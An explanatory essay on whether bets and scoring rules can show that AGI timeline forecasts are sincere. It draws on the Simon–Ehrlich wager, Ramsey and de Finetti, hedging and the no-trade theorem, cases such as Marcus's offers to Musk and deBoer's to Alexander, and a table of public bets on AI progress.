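# Bets and Scoring Rules as Tests of Whether AGI Forecasts Are Sincere

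## Forecasts of AGI and the question of sincerity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match humans across most intellectual work. Executives, researchers and bloggers publish forecasts of when it will arrive. Critics often reply that these forecasters do not believe their own dates. They may say, for example, that a company names an early year to raise money, or that a commentator does so to keep an audience. Their standard challenge is to ask the forecaster to bet. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), called intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". How much a refusal can prove depends partly on what the forecaster claimed.

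### What a forecast of AGI claims

Researchers have no agreed definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and evaluates AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten prefers an economic standard, which is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

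Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they do because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of six approaches to defining AGI, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, a fifth was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth rules out yes-or-no verdicts. Forecast dates also depend on the wording. Aguilera Briones cites an older expert survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same experts gave even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116, although the two descriptions sound nearly alike.

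In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions. By others, today's systems still lack essential faculties. The lack of an agreed definition complicates any accusation of bad faith, because a speaker can please an audience by choosing a definition that yields the date it wants to hear, without stating a false probability.

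An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given either as a date or as probabilities over dates. In June 2026, Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also described his single most likely scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2031. Someone reducing his forecast to one year could fairly choose 2031 or 2034, and an unfriendly headline writer could choose 2027, but no single year would show that he leaves a 25% chance for AGI arriving after 2045 or never. Giving probabilities also changes how his forecast should be judged if 2027 ends without AGI, because he gave that outcome a 75% chance, while a person who just said "2027" would be wrong.

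Newspapers have made this mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depicts very fast progress through 2027. When it was published, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but his median (the date by which he thought AGI as likely as not) was already 2028. Alexander saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario. When the group later published a new model, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that this and similar articles contained substantial errors, including the suggestion that the authors had been confident of 2027. Readers of those stories could easily mistake an ordinary revision for a retreat from a promise.

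A forecast that gives a date but no probability is hard to test with a bet. The AI company Anthropic has predicted something close to AGI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines how likely the company thinks this is. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50%, and others are harder to interpret. Until Anthropic gives a number, nobody can work out which bets it ought to accept.

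Many timelines are also conditional. Alexander's numbers are conditional on there being no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Since mid-2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A bet on a calendar date is settled by what actually happens, including any slowdowns, so an outsider who converts such percentages directly into odds will overstate how likely the forecaster thinks AGI is by that date.

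### Sincerity and accuracy

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they privately give it. A forecast is sincere if it states the forecaster's credence, whether or not it proves accurate. Posturing means stating a different probability because of its effect on an audience.

These definitions distinguish four kinds of speaker. The first two both believe what they say, but only the first turns out to be right. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI much later, have debated their timelines in public, and one of them will probably be wrong, but that is no reason to think either was lying. The third speaker is self-deceived. Money, friends or a career have biased his credence, which he then reports faithfully. His forecast may be worthless as evidence about AI, but it is sincere by the definition above, and he would bet on it. The fourth says what an audience rewards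 while privately believing something else. Critics who charge that Elon Musk's forecasts serve the share price are accusing him of this.

Forecasters can posture towards late dates as well as early ones, since some audiences reward sobriety, and the distortion can be small. Alexander is unusually open about this on a related question, the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. He publishes 20%, but writes that his real figure is a few points higher if there is no pause and a few points lower once he allows for one. He rounds because numbers like 18% annoy readers. He grants that he may also be attached to 20% because it has "socially useful properties", sounding neither too high nor too low. Strictly, his stated probability differs from his credence because of his audience, though hardly anyone would call that fraud. Anyone who accuses a forecaster of posturing therefore needs to specify the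 size of the gap as well as its direction, and a crude test will miss a gap of two points.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

People have bet publicly on ideas since at least 1870, when the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace staked £500 against a flat-earther. The modern model is the wager between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* had warned of disaster from population growth. Simon thought resources would become cheaper, and he invited Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each at the prices of September 29, 1980. If the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference; if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. Ehrlich's side could lose at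 most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss was unlimited. The prices of all five metals fell in real terms, and in October 1990 Simon received a check for $576.07 in an envelope from California (Kestenbaum, 2014).

Later advocates of betting turned the episode into a general rule. Caplan credits the economist Robin Hanson with converting him. The slogan comes from Tabarrok's (2012) *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, which defended the election forecaster Nate Silver after the New York Times's public editor criticised him for offering a bet on his own forecast. According to Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, Tabarrok wanted the newspaper to go further and bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied. A blind trust would choose the side of the bet at random, so Silver would have no outcome to root for.

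Ehrlich's loss shows that he was wrong about metal prices in the 1980s, but not that he had been pretending, and what he said afterwards suggests that he hadn't. Meadows (1991) quotes him saying that the bet meant nothing and that he still expected those prices to rise eventually. She also describes a loser from the other camp, the climatologist and greenhouse sceptic Hugh Ellsaesser. He had bet $100 against James Hansen of NASA, who predicted that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three separate measures. Hansen won within six months. Ellsaesser paid, said that Hansen had "lucked out", and kept his opinion. Both losers may have been stubborn, but each had bet money on his view and continued to express it after losing.

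Losing one bet is weak evidence even that the forecaster was wrong on the larger question. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the wager over all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, with an average return of 10.5%. Those periods overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 98 separate trials. An earlier study that took the century decade by decade found that Simon would have won five of the ten decades, and the century as a whole. Either way, the result depended heavily on the decade the two men happened to choose.

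The sequel is a harder case for the rule that honest people bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, on measures such as temperature, carbon dioxide and cropland per person, and Simon refused all of them. Critics said he lacked the courage of his convictions. Simon replied that his predictions were about human welfare, which these bets measured only indirectly. He compared them to asking someone who expected better results at the next Olympics to bet on the condition of the track. He would have lost 11 of the 15. Caplan still sides with Simon in *Truth Serum* (Bet On It), because anyone can write terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent will accept them. His reason seems right, and it means that even as strict an advocate of betting as Caplan allows an honest person to decline some bets.

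### From odds to probabilities

Odds compare what one side of a bet risks with what it stands to win. Suppose a forecaster risks $30 to win $10 on AGI arriving by a certain date. If the probability of arrival is p, the forecaster's average result is 10p − 30(1 − p) dollars, which is zero when p is 0.75. This is the bet's implied probability, the credence at which the forecaster expects to break even. It equals the amount risked divided by the sum of the amount risked and the amount to win: 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%. The opponent risks $10 to win $30 and breaks even at a 25% chance that AGI does not arrive in time, which is equivalent to a 75% chance that it does.

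A bettor who cares only about the money will accept these terms with any credence above 75%. Acceptance therefore shows only that the bettor's credence is above 75%, since someone at 76% and someone at 99% would both accept. This calculation also assumes that a dollar is equally useful whether or not AGI arrives, which is doubtful because AGI might upend the economy.

One of Alexander's readers argued in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that someone who gives AGI by 2027 a 25% chance should accept a bet at 3 to 1, losing $1,000 or gaining $3,000. Those are exactly the break-even odds for a 25% chance (1,000 / 4,000), so Alexander could expect to gain nothing on average. Someone who sincerely held that credence could turn the offer down and hold out for 4 to 1.

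The larger problem was the resolution terms, meaning the written conditions and the judge that decide who wins. The challenger wanted to decide the bet by whether employment in knowledge work was collapsing by the end of 2027, but Alexander had forecast what AI would be able to do. He expects a delay before AI actually does half of all knowledge jobs, and he gives only a 25% chance that the delay is shorter than three years. Another reader multiplied that figure by the chance Alexander gave his capability forecast and got 1 in 16 for that outcome by 2030. The calculation treats the two chances as independent and leaves out some routes, such as AGI in 2028 followed by very quick adoption, so the true figure on Alexander's numbers is somewhat higher. Still, 1 in 16 corresponds to odds of 15 to 1, so refusing a bet on jobs at 3 to 1 would have followed from his published beliefs.

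### Two rates for judging a test

Any procedure that a speaker can pass or fail, such as an offered bet, can serve as a test of sincerity. Its quality depends on how often sincere speakers pass and how often posturers fail. The self-deceived count as sincere here because their reports match their credences. When both rates are 100%, the test achieves separation, which for a bet means that every sincere speaker accepts and every posturer declines. One high rate is easy to achieve but does little to distinguish the two groups. For example, if the test is to repeat one's forecast on television, every sincere speaker passes, but so does every posturer.

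The table shows two hypothetical tests. In each, an observer initially considers the speaker equally likely to be sincere or posturing.

| Sincere speakers who accept the bet | Posturers who refuse it | Chance of sincerity after acceptance | Chance of sincerity after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 86% | 42% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |

In the first row, most honest people decline, perhaps because they dislike risk or distrust the terms. Acceptance is then strong evidence of sincerity, and refusal barely shifts the observer's estimate from 50%. In the second row, nearly every honest person accepts, so refusal is strong evidence of insincerity. But half of the posturers also accept, so acceptance is only weak evidence of sincerity.

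Caplan's charge against people who will not bet is thus a claim about the first rate. It holds only if nearly all sincere speakers would accept the bet on offer, and Simon refused one in 1995 even though he was apparently sincere. Inferring honesty from a forecaster's willingness to bet depends on the second rate, which posturers could lower by accepting bets whenever they value the audience more than the stake.

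## What accepting or refusing a bet shows

Advocates of betting seldom spell out why a bet should reveal belief, but their argument comes to this:

1. People accept bets that they consider favourable.
2. Posturers avoid bets that they expect to lose.
3. So a person who accepts a bet on a forecast believes the forecast, and a person who refuses does not.

Premise 2 supports the inference from acceptance and premise 1 the inference from refusal, so one inference can fail while the other holds.

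### Belief as a price

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described the established way of measuring a person's belief as proposing a bet and finding the lowest odds they would accept. He thought the method was basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people like or dislike gambling for its own sake. He also noted that proposing a bet might change the person's opinion.

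Ramsey's remedy was to replace money with a scale of how much the person values each outcome. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain outcome of value a and a gamble that yields b if a claim is true and c if it is false. He defined their degree of belief in the claim as (a − c) / (b − c). If dollars are a fair measure of value, a person who would pay at most $35 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 35%.

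In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability as the price a person puts on a bet. The person names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if a claim is true, and an opponent then decides whether the person must buy or sell at that price. Inconsistent prices guarantee a loss. If someone prices "AGI before 2029" and "no AGI before 2029" at $60 each, the opponent sells them both tickets for $120 and pays out only $100, whatever happens. Exaggeration is also risky, because the opponent can make anyone who names too high a price buy at that price.

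Ramsey and de Finetti used bets to explain what a degree of belief is, not to test sincerity. Tabarrok, Caplan and Hanson applied the link between odds and belief to people who might be insincere. This is harder, because someone who is posturing knows what the test is for. Public challenges are also less precise than de Finetti's scheme. The challenger usually fixes both the odds and the side, so the forecaster can only accept or refuse, and the answer gives an upper or lower limit on their credence instead of an exact number.

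### Kokotajlo and Erdil

A disagreement between two forecasters shows how loose that limit can be. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed their timelines on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that they mainly disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, by which he meant a process in which AI speeds up AI research until it produces systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

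A contract that pays $100 if this happens should be worth at least $50 to Kokotajlo and about $20 to Erdil, so both should expect to gain if Kokotajlo buys it from Erdil at a price between those figures.

| Price of the contract | Average gain to a buyer at 50% | Average gain to a seller at 20% | What a purchase shows about the buyer's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21 | $29 | $1 | At least 21% |
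| $35 | $15 | $15 | At least 35% |
| $49 | $1 | $29 | At least 49% |

The midpoint of $35 is the natural price to settle on, but if Kokotajlo bought at that price, it would show only that his credence was at least 35%. Someone who privately believed 40% and said 50% to impress an audience would also buy, and would expect to make $5. If Erdil sold at $35, it would show only that his credence was no higher than 35%. A price tests the 50% figure closely only if it is near $50, where a sincere buyer expects to gain almost nothing, so buyers prefer lower prices, which reveal less about what they believe.

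Even these two well-informed people would have had to negotiate the resolution terms. In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance to a "software-only singularity" within three years. In that scenario, AI systems keep improving AI research by many orders of magnitude without any growth in the supply of computing power. Kokotajlo talked about full automation of AI research, which he thought slightly more likely than not in 2027. These events differ from each other and perhaps from the one in Patel's summary. If the contract covered an event Erdil thought 10% likely, he would sell at any price above $10. Kokotajlo might also value the $100 less than the table assumes, since he would collect it only in a world where money could have lost much of its value.

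### Hedges and portfolios

The table also assumes that each man considers the bet in isolation. The forum post *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* relays an objection from the economist Noah Smith, who had written a blog post on Tabarrok's slogan. Smith argues from introductory finance that a bet is an asset, and that an asset's risk depends mainly on how it moves with everything else its owner has. A bet that pays out when things otherwise go badly for its owner is a hedge, and people willingly buy hedges, such as fire insurance, against events they think unlikely.

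Readers of the forum post gave examples of bets used as insurance. Stephen Hawking bet that black holes didn't exist after spending years studying them. He called the bet an insurance policy because he would at least win something if his work turned out to be about nothing. Another reader had landed an unexpectedly good job and considered buying options that would gain value if the new employer's share price fell. He was worried about losing the job and wanted some protection, but he didn't necessarily expect the company to fail.

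Hedging can change the break-even credence a lot. Suppose a translator and a shareholder in an AI company will each be worth $200,000 if there is no intelligence explosion before 2029. If there is one, the translator's wealth (counting future earnings) falls to $50,000 and the shareholder's rises to $800,000. Suppose also, as economists often do, that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Buying the contract at $35 gains $65 with probability p and loses $35 otherwise, so it is worthwhile when 65p / (wealth after an explosion) exceeds 35(1 − p) / (wealth without one).

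This holds for the translator at any credence above 12%, but for the shareholder only above 68%. The translator can therefore bet on an explosion while thinking it improbable, and the shareholder can refuse while sincerely giving it a 60% chance. The wealth figures are invented, but founders and executives of AI companies are in roughly the shareholder's position. We would learn little about their sincerity if one of them refused the bet at $35, while accepting it would suggest a credence well above 35%.

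A single $100 contract would not noticeably change either fortune, so hedging is an unlikely motive for most public bets, which involve small sums. It becomes a serious possibility with the large bets that critics want rich forecasters to make.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University like Caplan and Hanson, feared that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". He asked how scholars would feel about a duty to publish their investments instead, since "Those portfolios are their real bets." Caplan (2009) replied that an investment is a bet on several questions bundled together. Owning an index fund, for example, is a bet on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the average reward for bearing risk, but only so far as each affects share prices. A wager can isolate one question. Caplan agreed that people who give investment advice should reveal what they own. He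 thought the tax on ideas fell on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when criticised.

AI investments support Caplan's point about bundling. Cowen recently challenged people who worry about AI risk to make forecasts that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that such people mostly give him bullish investment advice. They have told him to buy Nvidia shares, to take a job at Anthropic for the stock, and to buy options that pay off if the whole market rises sharply. A person who gives human extinction a 5% chance and a person who gives it 85% both expect AI to become enormously powerful first, so their portfolios may closely resemble an optimist's. An observer could infer from those holdings that all three expect transformative AI, but not the exact date they expect it or how likely they think catastrophe is.

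Much of what people own cannot be bought or sold. The economist Eli Dourado observed in *Some points on betting* that people are a large part of their own portfolios. A commentator's career already depends on being right, so betting on the same opinions adds to a risk the commentator cannot escape. Dourado thought the prospect of winning should often outweigh the added risk, and concluded that observers still learn something from a refusal. He also concluded that bets add information even when observers can see a person's whole portfolio, because few other assets pay out on such specific questions.

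Cowen also objected more broadly that science, journalism and business have long succeeded with little use of small personal bets, relying on other kinds of stake such as reputation and sales. He interpreted the enthusiasm for betting as a wish to see people get their comeuppance. Hanson replied in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* that institutions can succeed despite the hypocrisy they tolerate. He compared someone who avoids bets to a restaurant owner who tries to hide things from an inspector. The inspector would assume the owner was hiding them for private gain, and Hanson thought we should be similarly suspicious of people who evade incentives for accuracy.

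Refusing a public bet is weaker evidence against a forecaster than refusing an inspection is against a kitchen, because the challenger has usually written the rules and profits if the forecaster fails, while an inspector applies the same published rules to every kitchen and gains nothing from a failure. Hanson's suspicion is more reasonable when a forecaster refuses every form of accountability, including bets on their own terms and public scoring of their forecasts.

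### The size of the stake

Suppose a posturer says 50%, believes 20%, and buys the contract at $35. The contract is worth $20 to him on average, so he expects to lose $15, which is Tabarrok's tax. On ten contracts he would lose $150 on average, a small sum if appearing convinced brings in subscribers or investors. The premise that posturers avoid bets they expect to lose money on is therefore doubtful for bets of this size.

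Raising the stake makes posturing more expensive, but it also drives away honest people. Take someone with savings of $100,000 and a sincere credence of 50%, who values money as the translator and the shareholder do. Buying 1,000 contracts at $35 would leave them with either $165,000 or $65,000. They would value that gamble the same as a certain $103,600 or so, which is more than their savings, so they should accept. Buying 2,000 contracts would leave them with either $230,000 or $30,000. They would value that gamble the same as a certain $83,000, so they should refuse it, even though they expect to make $30,000 on average.

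No single stake can test everyone's sincerity, because a sum large enough to make a billionaire hesitate would ruin most bloggers.

### Refusing for other reasons

The economist Scott Sumner has written the most detailed account of why a sincere person might not bet. In December 2024 he explained at Econlib why he had not bet "thus far". He had no ethical objection to betting and did not rule it out. He says small bets cannot change his life, and he dislikes both losing and taking money from friends. He would want his wife to agree to a large bet, and he knows she would hate to see him lose thousands of dollars on politics. He also expects that one famous win would lead hostile readers to keep demanding bets, some on questions too vague to settle.

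Sumner adds that when he bets with strangers, he knows he would pay if he lost, but he doesn't know that they would. Suppose he risks $35 to win $65 on something he thinks has a 50% chance of happening. If the other side is certain to pay, he expects to gain $15. If there is only a 50% chance that they will pay, his expected result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 65 − 0.5 × 35, a loss of $1.25. Doubt about payment can therefore make the bet slightly unfavorable even though his belief about the event hasn't changed.

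Sumner's behaviour before the 2024 US election is a useful test case because betting markets removed most of the worry about payment. He wrote on his blog that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning the election and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. He recalls that the market odds were 60–65% and 25–30%. By his own estimate, he could have paid $30 for a popular-vote contract worth $50 to him. He decided against it because he did not want to bother learning how the markets worked and opening an account. Trump won both the election and the popular vote. Unless Sumner misreported his views, he was a sincere forecaster who refused a very favourable bet.

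Sumner's other reason is philosophical. He believes nobody can forecast asset prices or the business cycle, and he worries that a culture of betting makes economics look like a contest in prediction when its real subject is policy. People who publish AGI timelines can't use this defence, because they have already chosen to make predictions. They can still cite the hassle, the risk of not being paid and the pressure to accept further bets.

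An honest person can also refuse a bet because the offer itself has changed their mind, as Ramsey suspected. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a strong version of this in 1982, now known as the no-trade theorem. The theorem applies to risk-averse traders who start with the same beliefs, would interpret any given evidence in the same way, and have already made every exchange that would benefit them all. If each trader then receives some private information, that information alone cannot lead them to trade if everyone's willingness to do so is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on. This is because each trader learns from the other's willingness. Someone keen to sell at $35 may know something that makes the contract worth less.

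In a simple case, again with invented numbers, a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and sees a contract on it for sale at $35. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the seller is an insider who knows the answer and sells only if the event will not happen. Otherwise, the seller just has an opinion and would sell in either case. She would therefore see the offer two times in three if the event is going to happen, and every time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, her credence after seeing the offer is (0.4 × 2/3) / (0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 31%. The contract is now worth only about $31 to her, so she is right to decline it even though her 40% forecast was sincere.

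The theorem is compatible with honest people betting. Kokotajlo and Erdil have heard each other's arguments and figures and still disagree, so they must be starting from different assumptions or interpreting the evidence differently, and a bet could suit them both. The theorem matters more when the offer comes from someone who may have private knowledge, such as an employee of an AI company who wants to bet on its next model. It also applies to the wording of a bet, because a challenger who has spent weeks drafting the terms probably knows better than the other side how they might be met by accident.

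Observers can disagree about whether a refused bet tested the claim in dispute. In 2009 the economist Greg Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman to bet on the Obama administration's growth forecast, and readers argued about the challenge in the comments under Caplan's post. One thought Krugman was right to ignore it, because he could consider the government's stimulus a success even if growth fell a little short of an optimistic forecast. Another replied that the two men had been arguing about the growth forecast itself, so the bet directly addressed their disagreement. Anyone who wanted to call Krugman insincere first had to settle whether the bet tested the claim he was defending.

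### Gary Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

The best-known silence in the AI debate is Elon Musk's. In May 2022 Musk said on Twitter that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI, responded by drafting a bet of $100,000. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other backers raised the total to $500,000 within days. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set out the terms. To count as AGI, AI would have to pass at least three of five tests:

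- follow a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives;
- answer questions about a novel with real understanding;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
- convert mathematical proofs written in natural language into a form that software can check.

They had heard nothing from Musk when the article appeared on June 3. They wrote that he should take the bet if he believed what he said, or admit that his statements were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches".

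In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus challenged him again, and an investor named Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In an open letter titled *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus asked Musk whether he would take the bet. Musk accepted neither offer.

The sums were large for Marcus but not for Musk. $500,000 is the same share of a $200 billion fortune as 25 cents is of $100,000. If Musk sincerely gave his 2024 guess a 60% chance and could have had the $10 million bet at even odds, his expected gain would have been $2 million, equivalent to $1 for someone with $100,000. Sumner did not think it was worth opening an account for gains that were much larger relative to his means. If Musk was posturing, he could also have afforded to accept the bet and lose. His silence is about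 as likely if he was sincere as if he was not, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion of him.

Wadhwa and Marcus's remark about hunches may be closer to the truth than either alternative. Ramsey's method assumes that the person has a credence to measure. Someone who says "probably around the end of next year" in a live conversation may never have formed one, and could be neither reporting a belief nor concealing it. A bet could still force them to decide what they think, but their answer would be new and therefore poor evidence of what they thought when they made the forecast.

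### Freddie deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI would not seriously disrupt the US economy within three years. DeBoer chose economic statistics because he thought terms such as AGI let people change the criteria later. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions that must all be true on February 14, 2029 for deBoer to win.

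| Area | DeBoer's conditions |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment no higher than 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labour force; no occupational category in the official statistics down by 50% or more |
| Growth | Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth of no more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years |
| Prices and shares | S&P 500 share index between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; average inflation between −2% and 18% a year |
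| Companies | Median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services down by no more than 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by no more than 45%; median real wage in computing and mathematical jobs down by no more than 60%; graduates' wage premium at least 30% |
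| Inequality | Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) below 0.60; income share of the top 1% below 35%; wealth share of the top 0.1% below 30%; median household income down by no more than 40% relative to the mean |

Alexander declined the three-year version but made a counter-offer: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." He said that his median for AGI was the early 2030s and that such large economic effects might take a few more years. *Precariat Musings* quoted the counter-offer in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026).

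According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer dismissed the answer as a motte-and-bailey manoeuvre, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He argued that 18% unemployment was not an extravagant figure for people who believed their own predictions. The two men had not agreed on a bet by February 18, when the interview appeared.

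The accusation does not fit Alexander's stated beliefs. At even odds, accepting made sense only if he thought it more likely than not that at least one condition would fail within three years. The estimates he published at Astral Codex Ten in June imply a much lower chance of upheaval on the scale deBoer had in mind. He expects adoption to be slow, so even if AGI had arrived on the day of the offer, he would have given only a 25% chance of AI doing half of all knowledge jobs by the deadline. Some of deBoer's conditions could fail with much less disruption, or for reasons unrelated to AI, but Alexander had no obvious reason to put the overall chance of a failure above 50%.

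Other people's estimates also favoured deBoer. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave him a 61% chance in February. If they were right, Alexander would have lost $1,100 on average by accepting. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, put deBoer's chance at about 60%, although Kling rejects deBoer's scepticism and expects many or all of the benchmarks to fall within six to eight years. So someone who thinks AI will transform the economy could have taken deBoer's side of the bet.

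A person could also take Alexander's side without expecting a transformation. The condition on occupational categories could refer to broad groups of jobs or to single occupations, such as interpreters and translators, and a small occupation might halve in an otherwise normal economy. On a separate Manifold page that priced each condition, traders gave this one only a 71% chance of holding, while a commenter there put the others at around 90%. DeBoer commented under Kling's post that he had found it hard to choose thresholds that would not make him lose because of a catastrophe unrelated to AI. He pointed out that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons other than AI. With terms like these, the side a person takes does not reliably show what they think about AI.

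DeBoer might have learned more by challenging Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who predicted faster change than Alexander ever had. That same month, Suleyman publicly predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* also quotes this statement. Someone who believes this prediction should find deBoer's three-year terms attractive, unless they expect employers to keep the staff whose tasks AI has taken over.

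Alexander's counter-offer is some evidence that he was sincere. He could have avoided the risk by naming a distant date or saying nothing. Instead he named 2036, which left him a real chance of losing, because in his own most likely scenario AI automates more than half of jobs only by the late 2030s. However, "the same bet" would have needed new terms for 2036. Productivity that grows by an ordinary 2% a year rises by 22% in ten years, which would break deBoer's 20% limit without any contribution from AI. DeBoer could reasonably have refused the 2036 version, and Alexander the original, while sincerely holding their views.

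### Putting numbers on yes and no

An observer can use Bayes' rule to weigh an answer after estimating how likely a sincere speaker and a posturer would be to give it. The observer multiplies the initial odds that the speaker is sincere by the chance that a sincere speaker would give that answer, divided by the chance that a posturer would.

Suppose that 30% of sincere speakers and 10% of posturers would accept a public bet. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but Sumner's reasons for refusing make a low rate among sincere speakers plausible. Accepting then multiplies the odds that a speaker is sincere by 0.30 / 0.10, or 3, and refusing multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. An observer who began at even odds would move to 75% after an acceptance and only to 44% after a refusal. If 10% of posturers still accepted, 91% of sincere speakers would have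 to accept for a refusal to cut the odds to a tenth of their earlier value.

Repeated refusals by one person are weaker evidence than the same number of independent refusals, because a person who dislikes betting will refuse every time for the same reason. Three independent refusals would multiply the odds by about 0.47, but three from the same person would lower them less. A billionaire who ignores one challenge from a critic will probably ignore the next, so observers learned little from Musk's silence in 2024 that they could not have guessed from his silence in 2022.

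## Public bets on AI progress and how they turned out

Since 2002, researchers, economists and entrepreneurs have bet publicly on the speed of AI progress. In each row of the table, the side that expects faster progress or greater upheaval comes first, and the implied probabilities follow the same order.

| Made | Parties | The first side wins if | Stakes | Implied probabilities | Judge | Position in December 2026 |
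|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Ray Kurzweil v Mitch Kapor | A computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029 | $20,000 to the winner's charity, at even odds | 50% / 50% | Panel of three | Open |
| 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky v Paul Christiano | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Reputation only | None; they stated over 16% and under 8% for gold | None | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
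| 2022 | Tomás B. v Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | AI passes at least two of seven milestones before 2026 | $500 v $500 | 50% / 50% | Written criteria | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| 2022 | Nathan Helm-Burger v Barnett and Besiroglu | The same, before 2030 | $1,500 v $500 | 75% / 25% | Written criteria | As above |
| 2023 | Barnett v Bryan Caplan | AI gets an A on five of Caplan's six latest exams by January 30, 2029 | $500 v $500 | 50% / 50% | Caplan, with an appeal | Open; Caplan is very likely to lose |
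| About 2024 | Holden Karnofsky v Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 v $5,000 | 17% / 83% | Caplan | Open |
| December 2024 | Miles Brundage v Gary Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 v $2,000, to charity | 91% / 9% | Agreed panel | Open |
| March 2025 | Besiroglu v Daniel Litt | AI can write top-journal papers in number theory by March 2030 | $250 v $750 | 25% / 75% | Litt | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
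| May 2025 | David Manheim v Vasco Grilo | US unemployment averages over 8% in 2027 | $1,000 v $2,000, to charity | 33% / 67% | Official statistics | Open |

### The Turing test and the Mathematical Olympiad

In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002), who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge exchanges text messages with a computer and with people, and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing left most of the details open in 1950, so Kurzweil (2002) set out rules for the bet in *A wager on the Turing test*.

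Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Even a machine indistinguishable from a person would pass the ranking test only about 50% of the time, or slightly more with ties, because its rank would be random. Kurzweil could therefore be right about machine intelligence and still need several attempts to win.

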